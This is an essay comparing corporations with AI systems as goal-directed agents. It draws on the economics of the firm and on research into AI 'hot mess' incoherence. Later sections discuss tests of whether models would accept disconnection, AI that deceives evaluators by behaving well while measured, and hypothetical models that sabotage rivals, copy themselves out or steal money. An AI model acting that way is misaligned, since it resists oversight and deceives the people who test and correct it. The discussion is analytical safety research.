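Firms grow slowly partly because they have to find and train people. Anthropic's staff grew by about 170% in a year, to about 5,300, so this limit is looser than Penrose's reasoning might suggest. But its revenue grew much faster, so revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code. Copies of a model need no training, so hiring would barely limit a firm if software could do all its work. Hiring still limits Anthropic to the extent that people have to supervise the copies and choose what they work on.

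Capital also limits the growth of software, because every copy needs a computer to run on. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure more than quadrupled in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all for the same purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* notes that rising interest rates could make such plans harder to carry out.

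Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips deliver 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms let the same chips do three times as much. Together these multiply the industry's effective computing power by about 11 a year, so it doubles every three and a half months. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, it would double every five and a half months.

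Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. A company with a fixed budget could therefore run four times as many copies of an AI system every year, which would be extraordinary growth for a firm. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The cost of employing a trained engineer has never fallen that fast. However, more advanced models may need much more computing power, which would use up some of the savings.

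A shortage of computing power could slow research in particular. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research without the company running short of computers for experiments. He takes this as evidence against the view that such a shortage would prevent any large acceleration, but thinks one might still slow research later.

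Demand is a more familiar limit on growth. Copying a model does not create customers for it. So far, though, demand has risen sharply. For example, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. An AI system that worked mainly on improving itself would need fewer customers, but somebody would still have to pay for its computers.

Rivals already seem to be slowing Anthropic's growth. According to Business Standard, Anthropic faces competition from OpenAI and from cheaper Chinese models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have cut prices. Meta and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's large customers, have been using their own AI tools more.

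A lead can also be harder to keep when software is easy to copy. Competitors can train their models on a more advanced model's answers without having its code, which is called distillation. Anthropic told investors that distillation had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue, from developers who paid for the answers they trained on. It cut this business back sharply in the third quarter, presumably because the sales were helping its rivals catch up.

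## Whether firms have coherent goals

Comparing a corporation to a misaligned AI system assumes that the corporation has goals. Jensen and Meckling (1976) rejected this assumption in *Theory of the Firm*, one of the most influential papers in the economics of firms. They described a firm as a legal fiction at the centre of contracts with workers, managers, suppliers, lenders, shareholders and customers. The contracts bring these people's conflicting goals into balance, and the firm's behaviour is the result, much as the price of wheat results from dealings between buyers and sellers. Jensen and Meckling thought that treating an organisation as a person with motives was as mistaken as treating the wheat market as one.

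Their theory still predicts how firms will behave. Suppose a manager who owns a whole company spends $100,000 of its money on a luxurious office. The manager bears the full cost. If the manager then sells 90% of the shares, the same office costs the manager only $10,000, and the other shareholders pay the rest. The manager will therefore spend more on such things than the other shareholders would like.

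Shareholders can pay auditors to watch the manager, and the manager can pay to provide guarantees of good behaviour, but neither removes the problem completely. Jensen and Meckling called the sum of these two expenses and the remaining loss "agency costs". They thought such costs arise at every level of management, and also in universities, unions and governments. On this view, a large company usually falls somewhat short of maximising its value, even if everyone in it is perfectly rational.

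A firm could have goals even though its members' goals conflict. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that a human mind is also made up of many simpler agents, which often compete. If he was right, conflict among the parts does not by itself show that the whole has no goals, because people have goals despite such conflict.

### A decision that every member opposes

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups really are agents, with beliefs and aims that can differ from those of their members. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) gives the example of a company owned by its three workers, who have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can all bear the loss of pay.

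| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each owner's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers conflict. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for giving up the pay rise but rejects giving it up. If the company votes on the reasons and derives its decision from the results, it will give up the pay rise although all three owners think it should not.

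If three people answered each of the three questions by tossing a coin, the majority would contradict itself in this way about 8% of the time. In a large group, the contradiction can be almost certain. For example, if 70% of the members say yes to each question, and their answers to the three questions are independent, only about 34% will say yes to all three.

In another of Pettit's examples, the votes take place months apart. A political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. A majority may favour that too, even if no single member holds all three views. The party then has to overrule the September majority, abandon an earlier promise or become a laughing-stock.

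List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always produce complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members, gives every member equal weight and treats every question in the same way. A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these conditions. For example, it can let its answers to some questions determine its answers to others, as the worker-owned company does.

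Pettit thinks any group with a lasting purpose will face strong pressure to do something like this. A group whose decisions contradict one another will not achieve its purpose, and outsiders will stop taking it seriously. He concludes that a group that keeps its judgements consistent over time, and acts on them, has a mind of its own in a modest sense. It has no consciousness, and no perception or memory apart from what its members provide, but nobody can work out its opinions by counting how many members hold each view.

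However, members can defeat this procedure if they foresee its outcome. Worker A opposes the sacrifice and could block it by pretending to think the danger is not serious. Only worker C would then call it serious, and the proposal would fail. B or C could also block it by misstating one opinion. Since all three dislike the outcome, it would be odd if none of them did so.

The example is more realistic for a large company where each question goes to different people. Safety staff might judge the danger, engineers the equipment and accountants the cost, while a company rule turns their answers into a decision. Nobody would need to think the decision was right overall. Arbital's article expressed doubt that corporations often act against the interests of everyone in them, but this is one way they could do so without anyone noticing.

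Some philosophers would still say that the company only behaves as if it had a mind. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) contrasts List with Manuel Velasquez, who holds that only conscious people literally have intentions. List replies in effect that social scientists describe firms, courts and states as goal-directed and could not otherwise make sense of what they do. This disagreement matters less than it seems for predicting a firm's behaviour, because an "as if" goal would be just as useful as a real one.

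### Departments that take turns

Pettit's argument depends on groups being under pressure to be consistent. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March explained how a firm can function without much consistency. They described a firm as a coalition whose members never fully agree on its purpose. The sales department wants enough stock to fill every order, the manufacturing department wants long, steady production runs, and the finance department wants little money tied up in stock.

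According to Cyert and March, managers do not weigh these goals against one another. They set a target for each and look for a solution only when the firm misses one. They usually start looking close to the problem, and they stop when they find something acceptable. If two goals conflict, the firm attends first to one and then to the other. In good years it also has slack, such as spare staff or generous budgets, which lets departments get what they want without settling their differences.

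Suppose a manufacturer wants to deliver no more than 5% of its orders late and to hold no more than 30 days' stock. In January 8% of orders are late, so it builds up stock. By June it has 45 days' stock, so it cuts production. In December too many orders are late again. A firm that maximised profit would compare the cost of late orders with the cost of storage, choose the best level of stock and change it only when circumstances changed. This manufacturer keeps reversing its decision because its managers' attention moves from one target to the other.

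Cyert and March showed that such rules can predict real decisions. They and their colleagues used a few rules of thumb to build a computer model of how a department store set its prices, without assuming that the store was maximising anything. The model predicted the great majority of the prices to the cent.

Jensen and Meckling kept the assumption that individuals maximise. They thought people had often misread the idea of settling for a good-enough option as a denial of this. Settling can be the best choice for someone who would have to spend time and money finding a better option. That may explain why managers stop searching early, but it does not so easily explain why a firm would alternate between two policies when it could learn from the last cycle.

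### Shops that ignore their customers' incomes

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit, but this is hard to test because outsiders rarely know what the most profitable choice would have been. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow estimated the most profitable choice for shops. They used checkout records from 73 American chains of food stores, drugstores and general discount stores to measure how much customers at each shop reduced their purchases when a price rose.

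The most profitable price depends on this response. If a 1% rise in price reduces sales by ε%, and ε is above 1 and stays the same at every price, the best price is

cost × ε / (ε − 1)

For example, a shop should charge $2 for an item that costs it $1 if ε is 2, but only $1.50 if ε is 3. Shoppers in poorer areas tend to be more sensitive to prices, so a chain that maximised profit should generally charge them less.

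Most chains charged nearly the same prices in all their shops. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain was giving up about $16 million of profit a year by doing so. People in the industry often attributed the practice to inertia among managers or to concern for the chain's image. But the differences in average prices between chains were broadly what the economists would expect from firms maximising profit. Assuming that a chain seeks profit therefore helped to predict its average prices, but not how its prices would vary from shop to shop.

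Other researchers doubt that the chains were making much of a mistake. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, estimated demand for 2,000 brands and found that shops in the same chain had fairly similar customers. A retailer with only its own data could not easily tell how customers' responses to prices differed between its shops, so a manager who set a different price for each shop might be reacting mostly to noise.

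Uniform prices might even be more profitable. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) describes a Columbia Business School study of digital camera sales in 1,600 local markets. The study found that a large chain could earn more with a national price than with local prices, depending on its competitors. This is likely because a chain committed to a national price cannot start a price war in a single town, so its rivals there have less reason to cut their prices.

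Even if chains are wrong to charge the same price in every shop, the mistake may lose them little money. Suppose a chain has two shops selling an item that costs it $1, and the price elasticity of demand is 2 at one shop and 3 at the other. The best single price is $1.67, at which each shop sells 100 units and the chain earns about $133. With separate prices of $2 and $1.50, it would earn about $138. Raising one price by 20% and cutting the other by 10% would therefore increase its profit by less than 4%. Profit changes slowly near its maximum, so a firm can be some distance from the best choice and lose very little.

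### Football coaches who kick too often

Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, studied a decision for which he could calculate the best option more directly. In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. If it fails, the other team takes over where play stopped. On fourth down, teams have therefore usually kicked the ball, either far down the field or between the goalposts for a three-point field goal, rather than "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards.

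Romer, an economist, argued that this was a favourable case for the theory. These choices affect a team's profits almost entirely through its chance of winning. The coaches who made them earned about $3 million a year on average, and more than a fifth lost or left their jobs each year. Coaches also faced the same decision repeatedly and could watch what every other team did.

Romer collected records of 732 professional football games from 1998 to 2000 and used the 11,112 situations that arose in their first quarters. Early in a game, an extra point is worth about the same whoever is ahead, so a team that wants to win should maximise its expected lead. For each position on the field, he estimated how many points a team with the ball could expect to gain over its opponent. He accounted for chains of events, because the value of one position depends on the values of the positions it leads to.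 Teams went for it on fourth down too rarely for him to measure their success directly, so he estimated it from third-down plays.

His clearest example is a team on fourth down two yards from its opponent's goal line. A field goal is almost certain to succeed. A touchdown is worth about seven points, and the team has about three chances in seven of scoring one, so both choices bring in about three points immediately. After either score, however, the opponent receives a kickoff, which is worth 0.6 points to it. If the attempt at a touchdown fails, the opponent has the ball very close to its own goal line, which is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. The expected values are therefore

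- going for it: 3/7 × 6.4 + 4/7 × 1.5 ≈ 3.6 points
- kicking: 2.4 points

Going for it would be the better choice even if the chance of a touchdown were only about 20%. Romer calculated that going for it would raise the team's chance of winning the game by about three percentage points, which is a lot for one play. Teams in his sample were in this position nine times and kicked every time.

Romer found the same caution all over the field. *strategies on fourth down from a mathematical point of view*, an article about his results, reports that a team on its own 10-yard line should go for it if it needs three yards or less, and a team at midfield if it needs five or less. In practice, teams almost always kicked early in the game. One objection is that defenders may play differently on fourth down than on third, which would make his estimates of success too high. Romer considered this and several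 other possible biases, and none changed the main result.

### What coaches did next

Coaches knew about the research. Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield* says that Bill Belichick, who coached New England, admitted reading the paper. But *What was lost?*, another statistical analysis, said years later that its authors knew of no evidence that coaches had changed their decisions because of it. By then The New York Times was running the 4th Down Bot, a program that told the public in real time what each team should do on fourth down.

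Teams went for it on fourth down more often in the following years. PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* reports that they did so a record average of 30.75 times per team in the 2025 season, compared with 16.72 ten years earlier. Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* dates the start of the trend to 2017, when aggressive decisions helped Philadelphia win the championship.

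The later results support Romer. If coaches had been right to kick, the extra attempts should have failed more often. Fox Sports reports that teams needing one yard in the opponent's half went for it 70% of the time in 2014 and 88% in 2024, while their success rate rose from 64% to 72%. Teams may also have become better at short plays, so the figures do not prove that the earlier coaches were wrong.

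Football teams therefore came to behave more like maximisers, but only more than a decade after an economist published the answer. Agency costs are one possible explanation. The writer Michael Lewis, quoted in Notre Dame Magazine, said that going for it might be excellent strategy but was "a risky career move". A coach who goes for it and loses gets blamed in a way that a coach who loses after kicking, as everyone else does, would not. If this is right, observers in 2000 would have predicted fourth-down decisions better by assuming that coaches wanted to keep their jobs than by assuming that teams wanted to win. Romer left open whether coaches had a different goal or were making a mistake.

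### Whether competition makes firms maximise

The economists Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) gave a well-known reply to this kind of evidence, arguing that competition will make firms look like maximisers whether or not anyone in them is trying to maximise. Firms that happen to do profitable things survive and grow, and others copy them. Unprofitable firms close or get new owners who run them better. Similarly, a plant grows towards the light without calculating anything, but an observer can predict its growth by assuming that it seeks light.

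The argument works best for large mistakes. An airline that sold every ticket for half of what the flight cost would soon go out of business. But competition acts on a firm's total profit, which one poor policy may hardly affect. Romer notes that better decisions on fourth down would have raised a football team's chance of winning only modestly, because such plays are a small part of the game. A team with good players and a cautious coach could still win championships, and its rivals might then copy the caution along with everything else.

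Competition can also be weak. The badly run Indian textile mills survived for years because better mills could not expand quickly enough to replace them. Football teams face even less danger of being replaced, since the league limits the number of teams and a team that loses every game can play again next year. Romer's evidence is therefore a good test of whether well-paid experts maximise, but a weaker test of whether bankruptcy eliminates firms that do not.

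Competition favours whatever keeps a firm in business, which can include lobbying, secrecy or a monopoly and may differ from what shareholders or customers want. So even where the reply is correct, it supports predictions about profit and survival better than those about a company's stated mission.

### When many agents behave like one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) tries to define precisely when an observer may treat a group as a single agent. It starts with a detailed model of the group's members and replaces it with a simpler model that contains one agent with one goal. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts what the group does, even when somebody changes the circumstances, for example by taxing an activity.

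Their simplest example is an actor-critic system, a common type of learning program. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims to get the highest prediction from the critic, and the critic aims to predict accurately, so neither aims to maximise reward. But if an action starts to bring less reward, the critic will lower its prediction and the actor will switch to another action. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single reward-maximising agent gives the same results as the two-part model.

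A firm can act as if it wants profit even when nobody in it is trying to maximise its profit. Suppose salespeople earn a bonus for selling whatever the accountants forecast will be most profitable, and the accountants earn a bonus for accurate forecasts. Product A makes $10 profit a unit and product B makes $8, so the sales staff promote A. If a new tax cuts the profit on A to $5, the accountants revise their forecast and the sales staff switch to B. Someone who assumed that the firm wants profit would correctly predict this switch. If the accountants were instead rewarded for optimistic forecasts, the sales staff might go on promoting A, and the prediction would be wrong.

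An observer can describe anything as an agent by choosing a suitable goal. A stone, for example, is a perfect maximiser if it is described as indifferent between all outcomes. To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues call something a non-trivial agent only if it would behave differently in some other circumstances. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of its members respond to changes around them.

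They then tested how much the answer depends on the way a group makes decisions. Their simulation had 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which voted on how much pollution to allow. A citizen's welfare was

*a* × *q* − *b* × *q*² − *d* × *Q*²

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the total for all five, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. Citizens gain from their own country's industry, up to a point, and suffer from the world's pollution. The researchers reduced *a* for various citizens, as a tax or a campaign might do, and tried to predict the new levels of pollution by treating each country as one agent with a formula of the same form. For comparison, they also made a prediction that ignored the changes.

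| How each country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when ignoring the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens state how much each outcome is worth to them and pay for the effect of their vote on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median citizen's choice wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under both voting systems, treating a country as an agent removed roughly 90% or more of the error. When a random citizen decided, treating the country as an agent did worse than ignoring the changes. The same people with the same preferences could therefore act very much like an agent or not at all like one, depending on how they made decisions. Part of the failure is unavoidable, since no model can predict which citizen will be picked. The test was also easy in one respect, because the countries' goals had the same mathematical form as the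 citizens' goals. Nobody has yet fitted such a model to a real company.

This approach makes Jensen and Meckling's dispute with List and Pettit less absolute. A firm may act like a market in some decisions and like a person in others, and one can test which description fits by changing the firm's circumstances and seeing which better predicts its response.

### Which goals predict what a corporation does

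The assumption that firms want profit works well for predicting how they will respond to large changes in cost or price. If a government doubles the tax on a product, most companies will sell less of it or charge more, and an observer can predict this without knowing anything about their departments. The assumption also helps to explain differences between firms, as it did with the retail chains. It works much less well for predicting details, such as the price in a particular shop, and choices that carry a risk for somebody inside the firm but not for the firm itself.

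Crime is one such choice. Arbital describes a corporation that might profit from assassinating a rival's chief executive, but most of the benefit would go to people other than the organisers, who could go to prison. A corporation may also pass up legal profits because a manager is afraid of being sued or has other things to worry about.

For narrower decisions, it often helps more to ask what the firm rewards the responsible people for doing. A bank that pays its staff for each account they open will probably get more accounts, including some that customers do not need, even if this eventually costs the bank more than it earns. People who say that such a bank "wants growth" will predict its behavior correctly while the bonus scheme lasts, but they may be surprised by how quickly that behavior changes when the bank changes the scheme.

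Assuming that firms seek profit predicts their behavior better than assuming that they seek survival, although the instrumental convergence thesis implies that almost any goal-directed agent will try to survive. According to Arbital, corporations sometimes act as if they wanted to survive and sometimes as if their executives were lazy in the face of competition. Boards also agree to mergers and takeovers that end their companies. A company that put survival first would refuse even a good offer, but shareholders usually prefer to sell.

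### Coherence theorems

Many arguments about superintelligence assume something much stronger than any of this, namely that the system will act as if it were maximising a single quantity. Part of the support comes from coherence theorems, a group of results in decision theory. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent choosing between gambles, and it has four conditions:

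- The agent can compare any two options, even if only to say that they are equally good.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Its preference between two options does not change if someone mixes both with the same chance of a third.

An agent that meets all four behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the gamble with the highest average utility.

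The usual reason for expecting a capable agent to meet such conditions is that others could exploit it if it did not. For example, suppose a firm's three directors have to choose between projects A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each director's ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the firm owns project A, a seller could offer to swap it for C for a small fee, then C for B, and then B for A, charging a fee each time. The majority would approve each swap, and the firm would end up with the project it started with, having paid three fees.

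Arbital states that neither corporations nor the people in them meet the conditions of these theorems. For example, people often change which medical treatment they prefer when a doctor describes the same results as deaths instead of lives saved. The theorems therefore do not imply that a corporation will maximise a single quantity, and it is not surprising that corporations do not pursue profit by every possible means.

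An agent can also avoid this kind of exploitation without meeting all the conditions. If the board changed projects only when all three directors agreed, it would refuse all the seller's offers and pay no fees. But it would keep whichever project it already had and have no overall ranking of the three, so it would fail the condition that an agent can compare any two options. Real companies have many such arrangements, including vetoes, fixed budgets and rules against reopening old decisions. These make a company harder to exploit but also less willing to change.

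The theorems describe how an agent behaves if it meets their conditions, but not whether training or competition would make an AI system meet them. They therefore do not settle whether such a system would be more like this board or like a maximiser. Firms have faced competition for centuries and still do not meet the conditions. This is some evidence that an entity can be very capable and highly profitable without becoming a maximiser, at least if it consists of people who want different things.

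## Whether more capable entities are less coherent

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that entities tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

He thought the usual story of an AI takeover depends on "supercoherence", meaning behaviour far more coherent than that of any person or institution. He doubted that intelligence produces it, for several reasons. People are apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, yet their goals keep changing and they often sabotage themselves. When language models misbehave, the cause is usually chance or a detail of the wording, and hardly ever a rival goal. Making a system serve a single goal should also get harder as the system becomes more complex.

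### Ranking 60 entities

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists totaling 60 entities, which included AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as corporations and governments. Five scientists, including the one who had listed the organisms, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

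He asked the intelligence raters to judge capability and to ignore how well an entity used it. He phrased the coherence question three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Each rater judged only one of the two qualities, did not know the hypothesis, and received the entities in a random order.

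Among organisations, as among living creatures and AI models, the entities that one group of raters judged smarter were on average judged less coherent by the other group. The raters placed the US Congress among the least coherent organisations.

At the same judged intelligence, AI models were judged far less coherent than living creatures. Organisations looked smarter than individual people, more coherent, or both. But at least one rater had ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every person, because organisations consist of people and the rater saw no other way to compare them.

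The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein thought the trend was strong enough to hold despite this, but admitted that the disagreement was a reason to be suspicious of what the question had measured. He called the study a pilot and its results suggestive, since they came from the opinions of a small group with similar backgrounds.

He also pointed out that people may call behaviour incoherent because they do not understand it. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but people can explain fewer of the things crows do. The trend could reverse if sufficiently intelligent entities used their intelligence to become more coherent, and he suggested watching for this as a warning sign.

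Even if smarter entities do tend to be less coherent, they may still be better at getting what they want. Sohl-Dickstein treated an entity's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 30 while the coherent fraction falls from 80% to 50%, effective capability still rises from 8 to 15.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

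Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and others replaced opinions with measurements. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the right answer and the model's average answer, so it measures mistakes the model makes consistently. Variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues defined incoherence as variance divided by error.

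Suppose a model writes a piece of code 30 times, and an automatic test scores each version 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. If six versions work, the average score is 0.2. The target is 1, so the bias is 0.8 and its square is 0.64.

| Versions that work | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 of 30 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 24 of 30 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
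| 29 of 30 | 0.033 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 97% |

For a single test like this, incoherence equals the success rate as long as the model fails at least once. A model that always fails therefore counts as perfectly coherent, and one that almost never fails as almost completely incoherent. Over many tests, incoherence can differ from the success rate. A model that always passes half the tests and always fails the other half has a success rate of 50% but an incoherence of zero.

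### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

Hägele and colleagues studied models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to nearly every question.

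On every kind of task, the models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched its answer to a question about disconnection almost every time.

Mistakes can be consistent, so the fact that everyone makes more of them on harder tasks doesn't make this result trivial, as a commenter claimed it did. In the table above, incoherence falls as the code fails more often. Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question, and the longer ones were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent.

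*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that comparison. A long argument can make a plausible case for more of the possible answers to a question than a short one, which may support only one or two. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

The results for larger models were mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger versions of Qwen3 were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 did not become more incoherent with size, even on the hardest questions.

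Hägele and colleagues also trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, they ended up closer to that point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

Two things made errors less incoherent. Allowing models to reason for longer helped slightly, except with Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the main finding, which concerned attempts that happened to run long, because here the researchers raised the limit for all attempts. Averaging several answers helped much more. If a model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 0.04 and the incoherence from 80% to 50%. Firms can similarly average several people's estimates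 of a cost. But an AI agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as sending a payment.

Hägele and colleagues suggest in a summary of the work that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They add that an AI could still coherently pursue a bad goal its developers had trained into it.

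### The dispute over the measure

The measure is the share of the error that is inconsistent, regardless of the error's size. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by forum user RobertM, describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so it counts as almost completely incoherent even though it is hardly ever wrong. RobertM asked why such a score should reassure anyone that the model would not coherently pursue goals contrary to people's interests.

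One of the paper's authors replied that such a model would be much better to have. If it pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal would probably vary between copies and from moment to moment, unless the developers had trained it on a bad goal. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a long, secret plan, since inconsistent failures are less likely to add up to one. It is less reassuring about disasters that a single failure could cause.

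RobertM also complained that the paper ignored AI systems that deceive people about their goals. The author replied that such a system would consistently bring about an outcome people did not want, so its failures would count as bias. That is right, but a deceptive system might avoid such failures while researchers were measuring it, and the tests would then show only its unintentional mistakes.

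The two also disagreed about how to summarise the results for larger models. RobertM said that in most experiments coherence stayed the same or rose with size. The author answered that two of the three main comparisons showed the opposite. But one of these was the 2023 ranking, which recorded opinions, and the other used the very small models that imitated a program. RobertM objected that the smallest of those models missed the target because they lacked ability, so their failures are not evidence about AI systems that want the wrong thing. The most relevant evidence, from ordinary language models, is mixed.

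The authors conceded part of the criticism. One agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. The same author proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as "inconsistent". *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later post, also attributes much of the disagreement to a single word with several meanings.

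A model can behave very differently from one run to the next and still be coherent within each run. For example, it might sabotage a rival in one run, copy itself to an outside computer in another and try to steal money in a third, following a careful plan each time.

### Dangerous without being consistent

An entity can also do great harm without being very coherent. RobertM argued that coherence, as the raters in the 2023 study understood it, is unrelated to how much harm one agent can do to another. Congress can pass laws that bind individuals who are much more consistent than it is. The East India Company took over Bengal even though Clive was also out to enrich himself.

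Low coherence would still be some protection against a plan that needs thousands of steps to go right. But AI companies are working to make their models reliable on long tasks like this. If any mistake ruins a 100-step task, a model needs to get each step right about 99.3% of the time to succeed in half its attempts. The author who replied to RobertM accepted that companies are reducing errors overall, but said they put no real pressure on the balance between consistent and inconsistent errors. Even if the remaining errors stay inconsistent, there may soon be too few to stop a long plan.

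In newer models, too, consistency does not simply rise or fall with ability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of a set of tasks. Over that period, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a problem in more ways.

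Part of this pattern may come from how Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency. A model that succeeds at a task with frequency *p* scores (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A weak model that always fails therefore gets a perfect score, which drops once the model improves enough to succeed occasionally.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compared more recent models on programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%, so their abilities were similar. But Opus 5.5's scores on the same task varied almost twice as much. Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks perfectly at least once and nine in all five runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 in all five. Someone who can check several attempts might prefer Opus 5.5, while someone with only one attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

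### Whether organisations gain or lose coherence

Sohl-Dickstein wondered whether the position of organisations in his ranking reflected a real advantage. Decision-making rules might help many people pursue one goal more steadily than any of them could alone, and this might be partly why people found organisations with a mission. If so, he suggested, AI researchers should perhaps focus on frameworks that let many models work together instead of making each model more powerful.

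A commenter on RobertM's post thought that Google is far more capable but less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees. The commenter meant that the parts of a large company are less well coordinated, and that it misses more chances to gain by rearranging them.

Another commenter noted that the coherence question in the 2023 study mixes this kind of waste with having complicated goals. Google could run its search engine, sell phones and rent out computers efficiently and still be hard to describe as pursuing one thing. By contrast, a manufacturer that repeatedly builds up stock and then cuts production undermines itself even if it makes only one product.

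Rules could make an organisation more coherent even if growth makes it less so. A company of 100,000 people is surely more coherent than the same people would be without any rules, but it may be less coherent than it was with ten employees. The ranking cannot show how strong either effect is, because it did not compare organisations by size or rules.

The trend among organisations might even come from how the organisations were chosen. Suppose there are 100 organisations, 25 in each of four groups: clever and coherent, clever and incoherent, dull and coherent, and dull and incoherent. Cleverness and coherence are then unrelated. But if all the dull, incoherent organisations fail before anyone hears of them, the survivors are 50 clever organisations, half of them coherent, and 25 dull ones, all of them coherent. Anyone who ranked the survivors would conclude that cleverness makes organisations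 less coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein suggested a more objective measure, the share of an organisation's money, staff or time that goes to things not directly linked to its mission. Researchers could use it to follow one firm as it grows, but they would have to decide what counts as part of the mission. A charity that spends 30% of its staff time on fundraising would look far less coherent if they counted that work as a distraction.

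## Firms made of AI agents

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist in a market economy, and why one giant firm does not employ everyone. He answered that markets and management both have costs. Someone who buys a service has to find a supplier, agree on a price and write a contract. An employer avoids much of this by telling an employee what to do. But as a firm takes on more work, its managers find it harder to direct, and they waste more labor and materials. Coase concluded that a firm grows until doing one more job itself costs as much as paying an outsider to do it.

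The limit on a firm's size therefore comes largely from the difficulty of coordinating its people. Six people form 15 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and 100 people form 4,950. Firms reduce this burden with departments and managers, but then a message may pass through several people, any of whom can misunderstand it. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives the example of a team that builds and documents a piece of software. Two people working side by side can keep the whole design in mind, but twenty people in separate subteams spend more time in meetings, lose details when they hand over work, and drift towards their own subteam's goals.

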